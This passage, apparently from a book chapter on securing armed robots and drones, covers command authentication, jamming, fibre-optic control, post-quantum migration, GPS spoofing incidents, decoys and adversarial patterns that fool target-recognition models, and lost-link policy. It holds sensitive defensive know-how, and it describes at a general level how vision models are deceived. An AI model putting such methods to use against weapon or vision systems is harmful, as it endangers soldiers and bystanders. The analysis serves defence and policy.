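A correct tag proves only that the sender had the key. Owners therefore have to get keys to the right machines, replace them regularly and cancel them when something goes missing. Engineers call this key management.

Issuing a key safely usually requires a physical connection to the vehicle. MAVLink recommends that the control station generate the key and pass it to each vehicle over a secure connection such as a USB cable. Two versions of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* differ on whether a key can be set by radio. In one, the autopilot ignores any attempt to do so. In the other, it accepts a first key over any link while the motors are disabled, and after that it accepts a new key only in a message signed with the old one. The second arrangement saves crews from repeatedly connecting cables, but the vehicle will accept whichever key arrives first,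 so the owner has to load one before the vehicle leaves the workshop.

Rotation, or replacing keys on a schedule, limits the harm from a theft that nobody noticed. If the base changes its keys every 30 days, a stolen key works for 30 days at most. Revocation means cancelling a key early, for instance because a robot has disappeared or an operator has changed sides. Revocation is slow when many machines share a key, as with common drone radios that use one fixed encryption key for a whole network. If 200 robots share a key and a technician needs five minutes with a cable to change it on each one, cancelling it takes almost 17 hours of work. If every robot had its own key, the technician would only have to delete the missing robot's key from the control stations.

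If each combination of station and robot had its own shared key, 10 control stations and 200 robots would need 2,000 keys. Public-key cryptography reduces this to 210 pairs of keys, one pair per device. Each device keeps its private key secret and can give its public key to anyone. A station signs an order with its private key, and the robot checks the signature with the station's public key, which cannot be used to forge signatures. The signature also shows which station gave the order, whereas anyone who holds a shared key could have produced the tag.

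Knowing who gave an order matters most when allies work together. If the base lends its shared key to an allied unit for a week, the unit can issue any order in the base's name until the base changes the key, even after the week ends. It would be safer for the robot to accept the ally's own key for a limited set of orders until a fixed date. Both armies then need compatible equipment and an authority they both trust to vouch for their keys.

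Units in the field often have good reasons to skip authenticating commands. Bellovin's point about the Predator's video, that soldiers would need keys and the training to protect them, also applies to orders. If an operator loads last month's key, the robot rejects its lawful commander's orders just as it would an insurgent's, and to a crew under fire the problem looks the same as a broken radio. A crew whose cheap drones each survive one flight gains little from authentication and may lose a drone to a mistake with the keys. Skipping authentication may be reasonable for a quadcopter carrying a single grenade, but it is reckless for a robot that carries a machine gun and spends years inside a base.

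### Getting an order through jamming

The main remedy for jamming is spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over a much wider band of frequencies than its data needs. In one form, frequency hopping, the radio changes channels many times a second in an order set by a shared key. In another, direct sequence, the transmitter combines each bit with a fast secret pattern, which the receiver also uses to recover the bit. A jammer without the pattern has to spread its power across the whole band, and the receiver filters out most of it.

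The advantage is called processing gain. Engineers measure it in decibels (dB), where 10 dB means a factor of ten and 3 dB a factor of about two:

processing gain = 10 log<sub>10</sub>(bandwidth / data rate)

A stop order sent at 10 kilobits a second and spread across a band 10 megahertz wide has a processing gain against jamming of 10 log<sub>10</sub>(1,000), or 30 dB. Video sent at 5 megabits a second over the same band has a gain of only 10 log<sub>10</sub>(2), or 3 dB. The stop order can therefore get through jamming that blocks the video.

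Suppose the receiver needs the signal to end up ten times stronger than the remaining noise. The order gets through if the jamming arrives at no more than 100 times the order's strength, but the video must arrive at least five times stronger than the jamming. In open air, received power falls with the square of distance. If the control station is 10 kilometres from the robot, an equally powerful jammer must come within one kilometre of the robot to block the order but can block the video from 22 kilometres away.

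The patrol robot's designers should therefore give the stop order its own slow, well-protected channel. The operator may then have to send the order without seeing anything, which is acceptable for stopping a robot but much less so for ordering it to fire. A stronger or closer jammer can still block the channel.

Spread spectrum adds little weight and does not shorten the range of a slow channel. It takes up bandwidth, which is scarce where many units operate together, and it adds expense. A hardened military radio can cost several thousand dollars, more than many of the small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia use up in large numbers. Crews of these drones have often switched to frequencies that nearby jammers do not cover, which works until the other side fields new jammers.

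A directional antenna concentrates its power or sensitivity in one direction. Making the signal ten times stronger this way roughly triples the range in open air. An antenna on the robot that points at the control station also picks up less noise from other directions. This helps a drone flying towards the enemy, with its operator behind it and the jammers ahead, but not if a jammer lies in the same direction as the station. A person or mechanism must also keep the antenna pointed at the other end of the link as the robot moves. A dish on a motorised mount is practical at a base, but an array of antennas that steers its beam electronically may be too heavy and expensive for a small drone.

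### Fibre-optic control

A drone can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and orders and video travel through the fibre as light. Radio jamming cannot disrupt this link, and the crew sends no radio control signal that would reveal its position.

Both armies in Ukraine flew large numbers of these drones in 2025 and 2026, commonly with 10 to 20 kilometres of fibre and sometimes much more. In early 2025 Russian crews used them against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, where jammers on the trucks could not stop them. Both sides have since hung netting over supply roads, which works whether or not a drone has a radio. This is strong evidence that fibre defeats jamming, but weaker evidence of how it would work on larger or slower robots.

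The cable limits range and takes up payload. Coated fibre weighs roughly 65 grams a kilometre, so 20 kilometres weighs about 1.3 kilograms without the spool. A drone that can lift two or three kilograms must therefore carry a smaller explosive charge or battery. Prices have varied a lot, but a long spool can cost as much as the rest of a cheap drone. Fibre also snags on trees and breaks in sharp turns, and the strand it leaves on the ground can lead the enemy back towards the crew. A trailing cable would be unworkable for the patrol robot, which circles the same fence all night, though the robot could plug into a fixed cable when parked.

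An outsider would have to physically reach a fibre-optic cable to send a false order through it, which is much harder than transmitting one by radio from a distance.

### Moving to quantum-resistant cryptography

Public-key cryptography depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve the ones in general use today, and AI models have begun to find weaknesses as well. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, the replacement algorithms published by the US standards institute NIST.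 Both companies now plan to move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had previously planned.

Three days earlier the NSA (2026), which sets cryptographic requirements for US military systems, had urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the same move immediately. It cited the AI companies' discoveries as well as quantum computing.

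The Department of War's (the Department of Defense's new name) *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) warns that an adversary who broke today's public-key cryptography could impersonate legitimate users and turn the department's systems against it. Such an adversary could also forge the signatures on software updates to install malware on weapons. Shared-key tags like MAVLink's would be much more secure, because a quantum computer gives little practical help in guessing a random 32-byte key.

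The Department of War's November 2025 memo, *Preparing for Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography*, mostly rules out dropping public keys and going back to shared ones. Units must stop relying on pre-shared keys as their quantum defence by the end of 2030, unless the NSA's own key system supplies them for its highest-grade devices. Going back would also mean distributing and revoking shared keys across a whole fleet again.

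The strategy gives the department's systems until the end of 2030 to support post-quantum cryptography or leave service, and until the end of 2031 to use it. An October announcement by the NSA (2026) requires new commercial equipment for national security systems to support post-quantum cryptography from 2027. In the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), Mark Dalton objects that "immediate", the word used in the December call, is an odd description of tasks that will take months or years. Some tasks have to wait for others, and only 16 post-quantum products had the relevant federal certification by September. Dalton supports starting at once but expects outages if agencies rush new algorithms onto equipment that cannot handle them.

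The objection is sensible, and the threat from armed groups strengthens it. No such group is likely to own a quantum computer soon. If one of the newly found weaknesses turned out to be exploitable on ordinary computers, a sponsor state might pass the method on, but an armed group needs neither a quantum computer nor that method to hijack a robot whose authentication is switched off. An owner short of time should turn on authentication first and then plan the migration.

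Long-lived weapons are the hardest systems to migrate to post-quantum cryptography because the old algorithm may be built into a chip, whereas a laptop can get the new one in a routine update. The NSA singles out the signatures on firmware, the basic software inside a device, and the hardware that checks them, because these may be difficult or impossible for owners to update after purchase. The strategy adds that embedded devices need certification and that any change to a weapon's software needs careful integration testing. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, says federal agencies have already identified older systems that would be too difficult or costly to migrate. Systems that cannot support the new cryptography get priority for replacement or retirement.

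The new signatures are also large. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures of 4,627 bytes at the strength that US national security systems require. On the patrol robot's 10-kilobit channel, one signature would take 3.7 seconds to send, compared with about a hundredth of a second for MAVLink's 13-byte signature. That is far too slow for an order to stop shooting. Designers can instead use the large signatures at the base, over a cable, to agree on a fresh shared key for each mission, so that each order needs only a short tag.

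The new quantum-resistant algorithms may themselves need replacing. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind ML-DSA and its companion standard, ML-KEM. The research did not break either in practice, but it left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. A weapon bought today should therefore have enough spare memory and processing power for another change of algorithm.

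Old and new equipment will also have to work together for years. Under the strategy, a system counts as quantum-resistant only once the vulnerable methods are no longer used anywhere along the data's path. While any old control stations remain in use, a robot must either keep accepting the old signatures, which leaves it open to anyone who learns to forge them, or refuse orders from allies who have not yet upgraded.

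## Robots misled about where they are or what they see

A robot that accepts only authenticated orders can still serve an outsider's purpose, because false sensor data can change what it does when it carries out a genuine order.

A false position sends a robot off course in the opposite direction. Suppose the commander sends the patrol robot 300 metres north, and a false satellite signal makes its receiver report a position 200 metres north of the true one. The robot then drives only 100 metres and stops 200 metres short. A drone ordered to bomb a set of coordinates would miss in the same way, so whoever chose the false position would have influenced who was bombed. The area covered by any rule against firing outside the base would shift too, because the computer applies the rule to the false position.

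Misleading a robot about where it is or what it sees falls short of a takeover, because the outsider can't order it to fire or cancel the commander's order to stop. The distinction is less clear if the outsider can watch the robot and keep adjusting the false position, since they are then more or less steering it. The two are still worth separating because they need different remedies. New keys stop someone from forging orders with a stolen key, but they don't stop a false satellite signal. A log of orders wouldn't reveal the deception either, since every order in it would be genuine.

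### The Texas tests of 2012

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position by timing signals from several satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. The civil signal of GPS, the US system, has a public format and no authentication. It is also so weak when it reaches the ground that a transmitter on a nearby hill can easily overpower it. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* compares the signal to the light of a 50-watt bulb 22,000 kilometres away.

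In June 2012 a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys tested GPS spoofing on a drone. The test, described in *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012), took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was an unmodified 10-pound helicopter drone, of a kind suited to police work, hovering 60 feet up. The spoofer was about 620 metres away. When the false signal indicated that the drone was rising, its autopilot made it descend, and a safety pilot had to take manual control to prevent a crash. The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) calls this the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can commandeer a drone.

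The drone took its height readings from an altimeter instead of GPS, but its software also used the GPS reading of vertical speed to predict the height, and the false speed was enough to drive the drone down. A second sensor is only a safeguard if the software compares its readings with those of the first, and this software blended them instead.

The team controlled the drone only briefly. An outsider trying to steer a drone along a chosen path must know its true position to within metres at every moment and predict both its intended route and how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that fine control of a drone by spoofing is difficult, although crashing one is not.

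### Iran and the RQ-170

Iran says it did something much harder six months earlier. In late November 2011 the United States lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed stealth drone that the CIA was flying from Afghanistan. In December Iran showed the drone on television, largely intact.

The detailed Iranian account comes from one anonymous engineer, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which put it on autopilot, and then fed it false GPS positions. By his account, it landed in Iran at a spot its navigation system identified as its home base, and the specialists did not need to crack its control signals. He blamed the damage to its underside on a difference of a few metres in altitude between the landing site and the base.

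The US government blamed a malfunction. ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) quotes a Pentagon spokesman who saw "no indication of hostile activity". Later statements were hard to reconcile. A congressional official told Fox News that the CIA's review had found a US technical problem, but the reviewers could not reproduce it. They suspected that one of the drone's data streams had sent its operator bad information, which raised the question, relayed by Iran Times, of whether the operator had landed the drone in Iran without realising it. SecurityWeek's *Air Force Says Iran Didn’t Down Captured Drone* reports that General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, said the service knew the cause and that Iran had nothing to do with it, but would not give details.

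Outside experts doubted that Iran could have found a stealth drone at high altitude, let alone imitated the encrypted military signal that was supposed to guide it. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, James Lewis of CSIS thought it possible only with Russian or Chinese help. If the drone was programmed to fall back on civil GPS when it lost the military signal, Iran could have avoided the encryption by jamming the military signal and forging the civil one, but nobody has shown that it did.

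A malfunction is the more likely explanation, because Iran's version depends on several difficult steps all having worked in a row. But US officials had an obvious motive to deny a hijacking, and they never published the evidence that would rule one out.

### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

The diversions of 2026 involved many more drones, and these were armed. That spring Ukraine attacked Russia's Baltic ports with long-range explosive drones, and some strayed into Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. AP's *Europe faces a Ukrainian drone problem as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026) reports that drones hit a power-plant chimney in Estonia and empty fuel tanks in Latvia, and that a dispute over how officials handled the drones brought down Latvia's government.

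Ukraine and the Baltic governments mostly agree that Russian jamming and spoofing pushed the drones off course. Russia denies the interference, and its foreign ministry has asked for evidence (Antonov, 2026, *Russia says Europe should show proof of claims about jamming GPS signals*).

Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, went further in May and said that Russia was redirecting the drones "deliberately". Other Lithuanian officials were more cautious. In April the defence minister declined to comment when Ukraine made the same claim, according to BNS's *Lithuania declines comment on claim Russia diverted Ukrainian drones to Baltics* (2026). In late May an adviser to Lithuania's president said only that deliberate redirection was possible, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). Ukraine says it has intelligence proving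 intent but has not published it.

Lithuania's most concrete evidence is about Russia's equipment, so it indicates Russia's capabilities but not its intentions. A deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator said that Russia had gone from three spoofing antennas in early 2025 to 36 in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he put their reach at 450 kilometres but did not explain how it was measured.

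There are also reasons to doubt that Russia steered the drones precisely. A single false broadcast gives every receiver in range roughly the same wrong position, so where each drone ends up depends on its own route and software. Russia might push drones in a general direction this way, but to hit a particular fuel tank it would have to track and manage each drone individually. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points out that only a few of the hundreds of drones launched went astray, and attributes the strays to Russia defending itself. Just Security also leaves open whether the diversions were an unintended by-product. A Swedish military source instead told Reuters that the incursions happen because Ukraine deliberately flies drones close to the border, knowing that Russia will not risk firing into NATO territory, but Ukraine denies this.

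In September 2026 a NATO jet shot down a Russian drone over Lithuania. President Gitanas Nausėda thought Ukrainian electronic warfare had most likely diverted it from a target in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026). If he was right, interference can send an armed drone into a third country even when nobody aimed it there. There is good evidence that spoofing has moved armed drones across borders, but weak evidence that anyone chose where they came down.

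### Which of these needed a state

Russia's network needed a state to run it, because dozens of transmitters have to operate for months on territory that Russia's neighbours cannot attack without starting a war. Iran's capture of the RQ-170, if it happened as the engineer described, may have needed two states.

The Texas test needed only the resources of a university laboratory. Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 academic researchers could each build a comparable spoofer within a year, and that a cheap commercial signal simulator would be enough to confuse a civil drone. Radios that process signals mostly in software have since made spoofing easier. An armed group could therefore plausibly make a robot that relies on civil GPS get lost or crash, but nobody has publicly demonstrated steering a well-protected military robot to a chosen victim.

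### Checking the satellite signal

Military satellite signals follow a pattern that depends on a secret key, so an outsider cannot generate a convincing copy. They can still jam the signal, or record it and rebroadcast it with a delay. If a robot switches to the civil signal whenever it loses the military one, an attacker can force the switch by jamming, so the robot is no better protected than one that uses only the civil signal. Governments restrict receivers for the military signal to their own forces and close allies.

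Galileo, the European Union's system, has offered free authentication on its civil signal since July 2025:

1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data with a tag, computed with a key that Galileo has not yet released.
2. About half a minute later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver checks that the key belongs to a series whose starting point carries Galileo's digital signature.
4. It recomputes the tag. If the tags match, the data is genuine, because nobody outside Galileo had the key when the tag arrived.

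The receiver needs its own reasonably accurate clock, or a forger could use a key that Galileo had already released. The scheme protects only the data in the signal, but a receiver computes its position from the signal's arrival time. A delayed copy of a genuine broadcast can therefore carry a valid tag and still produce a false position. Civil GPS has no comparable service of its own, although Japan's regional system broadcasts signatures for GPS data.

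An antenna array can detect delayed copies of real satellite signals as well as forged ones. Real signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, but all the false signals from one transmitter arrive from the same direction. The array finds that direction by comparing what its antennas receive, then suppresses signals from it, which also weakens jamming. An array of *n* antennas can suppress signals from at most *n* − 1 directions, so a robot big enough to carry four antennas can suppress three transmitters.

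### Checking position without satellites

An inertial unit measures the robot's own acceleration and rotation, so a false radio signal can't deceive it. The computer adds up acceleration to get speed, and speed to get distance. If the unit misreads acceleration by a constant amount *b*, called its bias, the error in position after a time *t* is

position error = ½ *b t*<sup>2</sup>

With an accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the position error after one minute is ½ × 0.01 × 60<sup>2</sup>, or 18 metres. After ten minutes it is 1,800 metres. If the satellite receiver reports a position 500 metres from the inertial estimate after one minute, something is clearly wrong. After ten minutes, the inertial error alone could explain that disagreement. The check is therefore useful for minutes but becomes weak over hours. Corrections for gravity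 slow the error's growth over hours, so the formula overstates it, but a cheap unit will still be kilometres out by then. A unit with a hundredth of the bias would keep the error to 18 metres for ten minutes, but such units can cost far more than a small drone.

Inertial measurement works well alongside authentication of satellite signals. Its position error grows to only 4.5 metres during the half-minute that a Galileo receiver waits for a key. The civil GPS schemes under discussion in 2012 would have left five minutes between checks of each signal, long enough for the error to reach 450 metres.

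An attacker can shift the false position so slowly that it stays within the inertial estimate's margin of error. Many navigation systems make this easier by continually correcting the inertial estimate with satellite positions, so the false signal gradually corrupts the estimate that should expose it. The remedy is to keep a second inertial estimate that satellite data never corrects, and to restart it only from a position the robot has confirmed in some other way.

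A camera can provide that confirmation by matching the ground below to stored pictures. Each match resets the inertial error, so the combination is useful on long flights. Matching works poorly over open sea, fresh snow or fog. Locating the patrol robot is easier because it can count its wheel turns and check them against fixed fence posts.

A robot whose software detects a false signal still needs a safe way to carry on without satellites. In May 2012 a reconnaissance drone in South Korea crashed into its own control station and killed an engineer. According to Scientific American, North Korean GPS jamming most likely started the chain of events, and the operators' mistakes contributed.

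In *Taking It to the House*, Humphreys (2012) told Congress that even the best defences against spoofing are not foolproof. He recommended requiring spoof-resistant navigation on civil drones over 18 pounds. That weight limit would have exempted the drone his team had just brought down. His team proposed a test in which a navigation system would have to withstand or detect each of four standard attacks. Armed robots of any weight need a similar test.

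### Fooling target recognition

Target-recognition software gives each object in an image a score for labels such as "truck" or "tank", and reports a label if its score is high enough. An outsider can try to lower the score of a real target so that the robot ignores it, or raise the score of something harmless so that the robot attacks it. Raising the score is more dangerous because it lets the outsider choose a victim.

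Armies used decoys long before software looked for targets, and both sides in Ukraine use inflatable and wooden ones. Software adds weaknesses because it relies on different features than people do. A person would still recognise a parked plane with tyres on its wings, but in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that laying tyres there, as Russia had done with its bombers, made it hard for many image-recognition models to identify the aircraft.

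Researchers have also computed patterns that push a score in a chosen direction. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that stickers on a stop sign could make a laboratory model misread it in every still picture they tested and in about 85 percent of video frames from a moving car. Such results don't always carry over to finished products. In 2025 Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tried published attacks on the sign readers of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time on particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than laboratory work had suggested. One likely reason is that many of the cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it, so hiding it briefly has little effect. In 2026 Shaoyuan Xie and colleagues, also at Irvine, presented tests in which a patterned umbrella drew commercial person-following drones dangerously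 close.

None of these tests involved a weapon, and there seems to be no public field test in which a computed pattern made an armed robot attack the wrong thing. Distance, weather and viewing angle all weaken such patterns, and armies keep their models secret. That secrecy may not last, because robots of one type often run the same model, so an armed group needs to capture only one. For now, a heated inflatable truck is probably the greater threat, since it requires no knowledge of the software.

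### Defences against decoys

A second kind of sensor helps if the same trick doesn't fool both. If a decoy fools the patrol robot's daylight and thermal cameras one time in ten each, and the failures are independent, it fools both at once one time in a hundred. With the heated truck, the failures aren't independent, because its maker designed it to fool both cameras. Radar or a laser rangefinder adds more protection than a third camera would, because it measures something different from either camera, but it also adds weight and uses more power.

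Human confirmation works well against computed patterns, which rarely fool people, but less well against good decoys, which often do. The operator has to examine the video itself, because a box already labelled "truck" encourages automation bias. Confirmation also depends on live video, which is much easier to jam than a short command. An outsider could therefore prevent confirmation by jamming the video just before a decoy comes into view, and the robot should not be allowed to fire without confirmation when that happens.

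Designers can also make the robot refuse to fire when its software has low confidence in what it has identified. This helps when visibility is poor, such as when a vehicle is half hidden in fog. It is a poor defence against a pattern computed to fool the software, because a successful pattern produces a wrong answer with high confidence. Disagreement between sensors is a better reason to refuse, for example when the camera software reports a moving truck but the thermal camera detects no engine heat.

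The drawback of refusal is that anyone who can confuse the robot can stop it from firing. At the base, this means a delay of a few seconds while the operator looks for himself. A system that shoots down incoming missiles can't wait that long, so its designers can reasonably accept more uncertainty, provided it fires only at things that move like missiles.

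## What the robot should do when it loses contact

A robot that checks its orders and its sensors still needs an instruction for when orders stop arriving. A jammer, a hill, a broken antenna and a destroyed control station all stop valid messages from reaching the robot. Its receiver may detect unusual noise, but the robot cannot establish what has happened at the other end. Designers therefore have to choose in advance what it does when it loses contact, and anyone who can jam the link can trigger that behavior.

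### How a robot detects lost contact

The control station usually sends a short message called a heartbeat about once a second, even when the operator has no new order. Each heartbeat restarts a timer on the robot. If the timer reaches a set limit, the robot begins its lost-link behaviour. The patrol robot might halt whenever a parked truck blocks the radio if the limit is two seconds, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second with a 30-second limit would cover 600 metres before reacting. Heartbeats need the same tags and counters as orders, because otherwise an attacker could replay old heartbeats to keep the timer from reaching its limit while the operator's orders were not getting through.

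The timer can let the robot carry on until someone tells it to stop, or only while someone keeps telling it to continue. Jamming blocks the order to stop under the first rule, but stops the robot under the second. The second rule is usually better for a gun, because wrongly failing to fire tends to do less harm than wrongly continuing to fire.

Contact can also be partly lost, for example when jamming blocks the video but not the slower stop order. The station's heartbeat signal can include whether video is arriving. If it isn't, the gun should lock while the robot keeps driving. The full lost-link behaviour should begin only when the heartbeats stop too.

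### What each response gives a jammer

| Response | What an armed group gains by jamming | What the owner loses | Who may be hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in place | A halted robot at a spot the group chose | The patrol, and the robot if the group reaches it first | Soldiers who relied on its protection |
| Return home | An unguarded area, and a trail to the crew | The mission | The crew, if the group follows the drone |
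| Land at once | A drone it may be able to collect | Often the drone | People under the landing spot |
| Loiter | Time, and a target that flies in circles | Fuel, then the drone if contact never returns | People below when the fuel runs out |
| Destroy itself | A destroyed robot for the price of some jamming | The robot, even if only a hill blocked the signal | Anyone nearby, including the owner's soldiers |
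| Finish the approved attack | Very little | The power to call the attack off | People who have reached the target since the approval |
| Choose new targets | A chance to draw fire onto others with decoys | Any say over who is attacked | Anyone the software mistakes for an enemy |

For the patrol robot, the best choice is to stop with the gun locked. Guards can walk to it, and those in the guardhouse will notice the lost contact, so the commander can send soldiers to the fence within minutes. Driving home would leave the same gap in the patrol and put an unsupervised vehicle among people in the dark. Some owners want a robot to destroy itself to protect secrets, but that makes little sense inside their own base. Finishing an approved attack is harder to rule out. If the link fails half a second after the operator selects the truck, the robot could reasonably complete that burst of fire, but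 not chase the truck behind a barracks.

A fixed-wing drone can't stop in mid-air, so when it loses contact it typically climbs to try to regain a line of sight, circles for a set time, and then flies home along a stored route. An armed group can learn that sequence by jamming the drone once and watching, so owners should vary the route and the waiting time. The drone also needs an accurate position to get home. In the Iranian engineer's account of the RQ-170's capture, the captors jammed the drone and fed it a false position. A drone that falls back on satellite navigation alone is vulnerable to the same attack. Many small attack drones are built for one flight and have no useful return procedure.

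The programmed response can itself fail. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unarmed helicopter drone, lost contact during a test in Maryland. A software fault kept it from turning back, and it flew 23 miles towards Washington and into restricted airspace before operators regained control. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper over Afghanistan and sent a fighter to shoot it down before it could cross the northern border. Nobody blamed jamming in either case. Both show why owners need to test lost-link behaviour by cutting the link.

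Designers also have to decide what the patrol robot does when contact returns. If it automatically resumed its last task, an outsider could pause and restart it by switching a jammer on and off. It is safer for the robot to report its position and wait for a new order.

### Why no response is fail-safe everywhere

A system is fail-safe if the failure of a part automatically puts it into a state that does little harm. In a train's air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. This works because a stopped train is nearly always less dangerous than a runaway one.

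Nothing a lethal robot can do, including stopping, is harmless in every setting. Stopping is safe inside the base, but on a public road the robot could block an ambulance. A drone that can land safely in a desert would endanger people if it came down in a crowded stadium. The interests of owners and bystanders may also conflict, because the route most likely to preserve an armed drone may take it over a town.

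It helps to treat the weapon and the vehicle separately. Locking the weapon does little harm in most places, whatever the vehicle does next. The main exception is a weapon that protects people from incoming fire. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980. Its operator can switch it to an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. If it locked itself during a missile attack, the crew would be exposed. But the operator is on the same ship and needs no radio to reach the gun, so it is one of the weapons least likely to lose contact.

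### The lost-communications clause

US policy once had an explicit rule about lost contact. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive, since replaced, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. They could still finish an approved attack. Without such a rule, jamming a semi-autonomous weapon's communications could cause it to start selecting and attacking targets on its own.

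The 2023 text drops the 2012 clause. The Department of Defense now exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode "in which they are intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to pick new targets after losing contact would have such a mode, so it would need senior approval. In practice, this may be close to the old position, because meeting the 2012 clause was one of the conditions for avoiding senior approval, and officials could still approve weapons that did not meet it. But engineers now have to infer a rule that the 2012 text stated outright.

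The nearest surviving rule also applies to autonomous weapons. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. When the link is down, it can only end the engagement. But the rule allows a weapon to continue within those limits however long it has been out of contact.

Officials seem not to have publicly explained why they deleted the lost-communications clause. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to a different deletion, that of the 2012 wording about losing control of a weapon "to unauthorized parties". An official replied that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgment. Neither the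 Human Rights Watch review nor Paul Scharre's line-by-line notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) mentions the lost-communications clause. Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), led the group that drafted the 2012 version. He said he would comment only on the most significant changes, so he may have considered the clause redundant.

Scharre did notice a related change. The 2012 directive exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if people were beside them and could shut them down by hand. The 2023 version drops that condition. Jamming can't stop someone beside a weapon from switching it off by hand, so a weapon stationed away from people depends much more on what it is programmed to do when it loses contact.

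In June 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO bill, which would make the clause law and widen it. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) presents the bill as establishing and expanding existing Defense Department requirements, but this requirement had lapsed three years earlier. The two versions compare as follows:

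| | 2012 directive | HALO bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Department policy | Federal law, if Congress passes it |
| Weapons covered, on uncrewed platforms | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous and autonomous |
| What the weapon may not select after losing contact, unless an operator already has | Individual targets and specific target groups | The same, plus general classes and specific types of target |
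| Finishing an approved attack | Allowed | Allowed |

The bill's bigger change is to cover autonomous weapons, because a main reason for building them is to attack without contact with an operator. The bill would let an autonomous drone choose its own targets while its operator could reach it, but the drone would have to stop choosing them once someone jammed the link.

The bill's wording is open to dispute on two points. If an operator selects every tank of a certain model before launch, a lawyer could argue that the drone may attack any of them because the operator has "previously selected" the type. The separate ban on engaging unselected individual targets supports the opposite reading. A manufacturer could also argue that the clause never applies to a weapon built without a radio, since it has no communications to lose. Congress could settle both points by requiring the operator to have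 selected the particular target or group, whether or not the weapon ever had a communications link.

The clause may not become law in this form. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee based its text largely on a different bill, which calls for fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Manual control would help a guard standing next to the patrol robot, but not the crew of a drone that no longer receives their signals.

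### Does autonomy protect against hacking?

If outsiders attack robots through their links, it is tempting to conclude that a robot without a link would be safer:

1. To take over a robot, an outsider has to send it orders over a live link.
2. An autonomous weapon system needs no live link once someone has activated it.
3. So nobody can take over an autonomous weapon system after activation.
4. So it is safer than a robot that people steer.

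Premise 1 is false, because a robot does not get its orders only by radio. Before a mission, someone loads a file that sets the route, the area and the kinds of target to look for. If an intruder alters that file on the planning computer, the robot will carry out the intruder's orders without receiving any radio message. A false software update can have the same effect, and so can a group that captures a robot and manages to reprogram it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper by Vignard for UNIDIR, adds hidden flaws in commercial components, tampered training data and deceived sensors to these risks. Remotely steered robots share these weaknesses, but their pilots may notice when a drone turns the wrong way. An autonomous weapon makes more of its decisions from the file and the software, and there may be nobody watching it.

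An autonomous weapon can work without a radio link, but most owners want to be able to recall it or move it to another area, so they leave in a receiver that an outsider can attack. Removing the receiver stops forged radio orders, but a homing missile that pursues one target chosen by a person can also work without a receiver. An owner could therefore get the same protection without letting software choose whom to attack.

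A weapon that stays out of contact for long is also harder to repair. Vignard asks how its operators would know that nobody had compromised it, and whether they could patch, recall or shut it down if someone found a flaw. She cites Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years. Odd behaviour might not alert operators either, if they are used to AI making surprising but successful moves.

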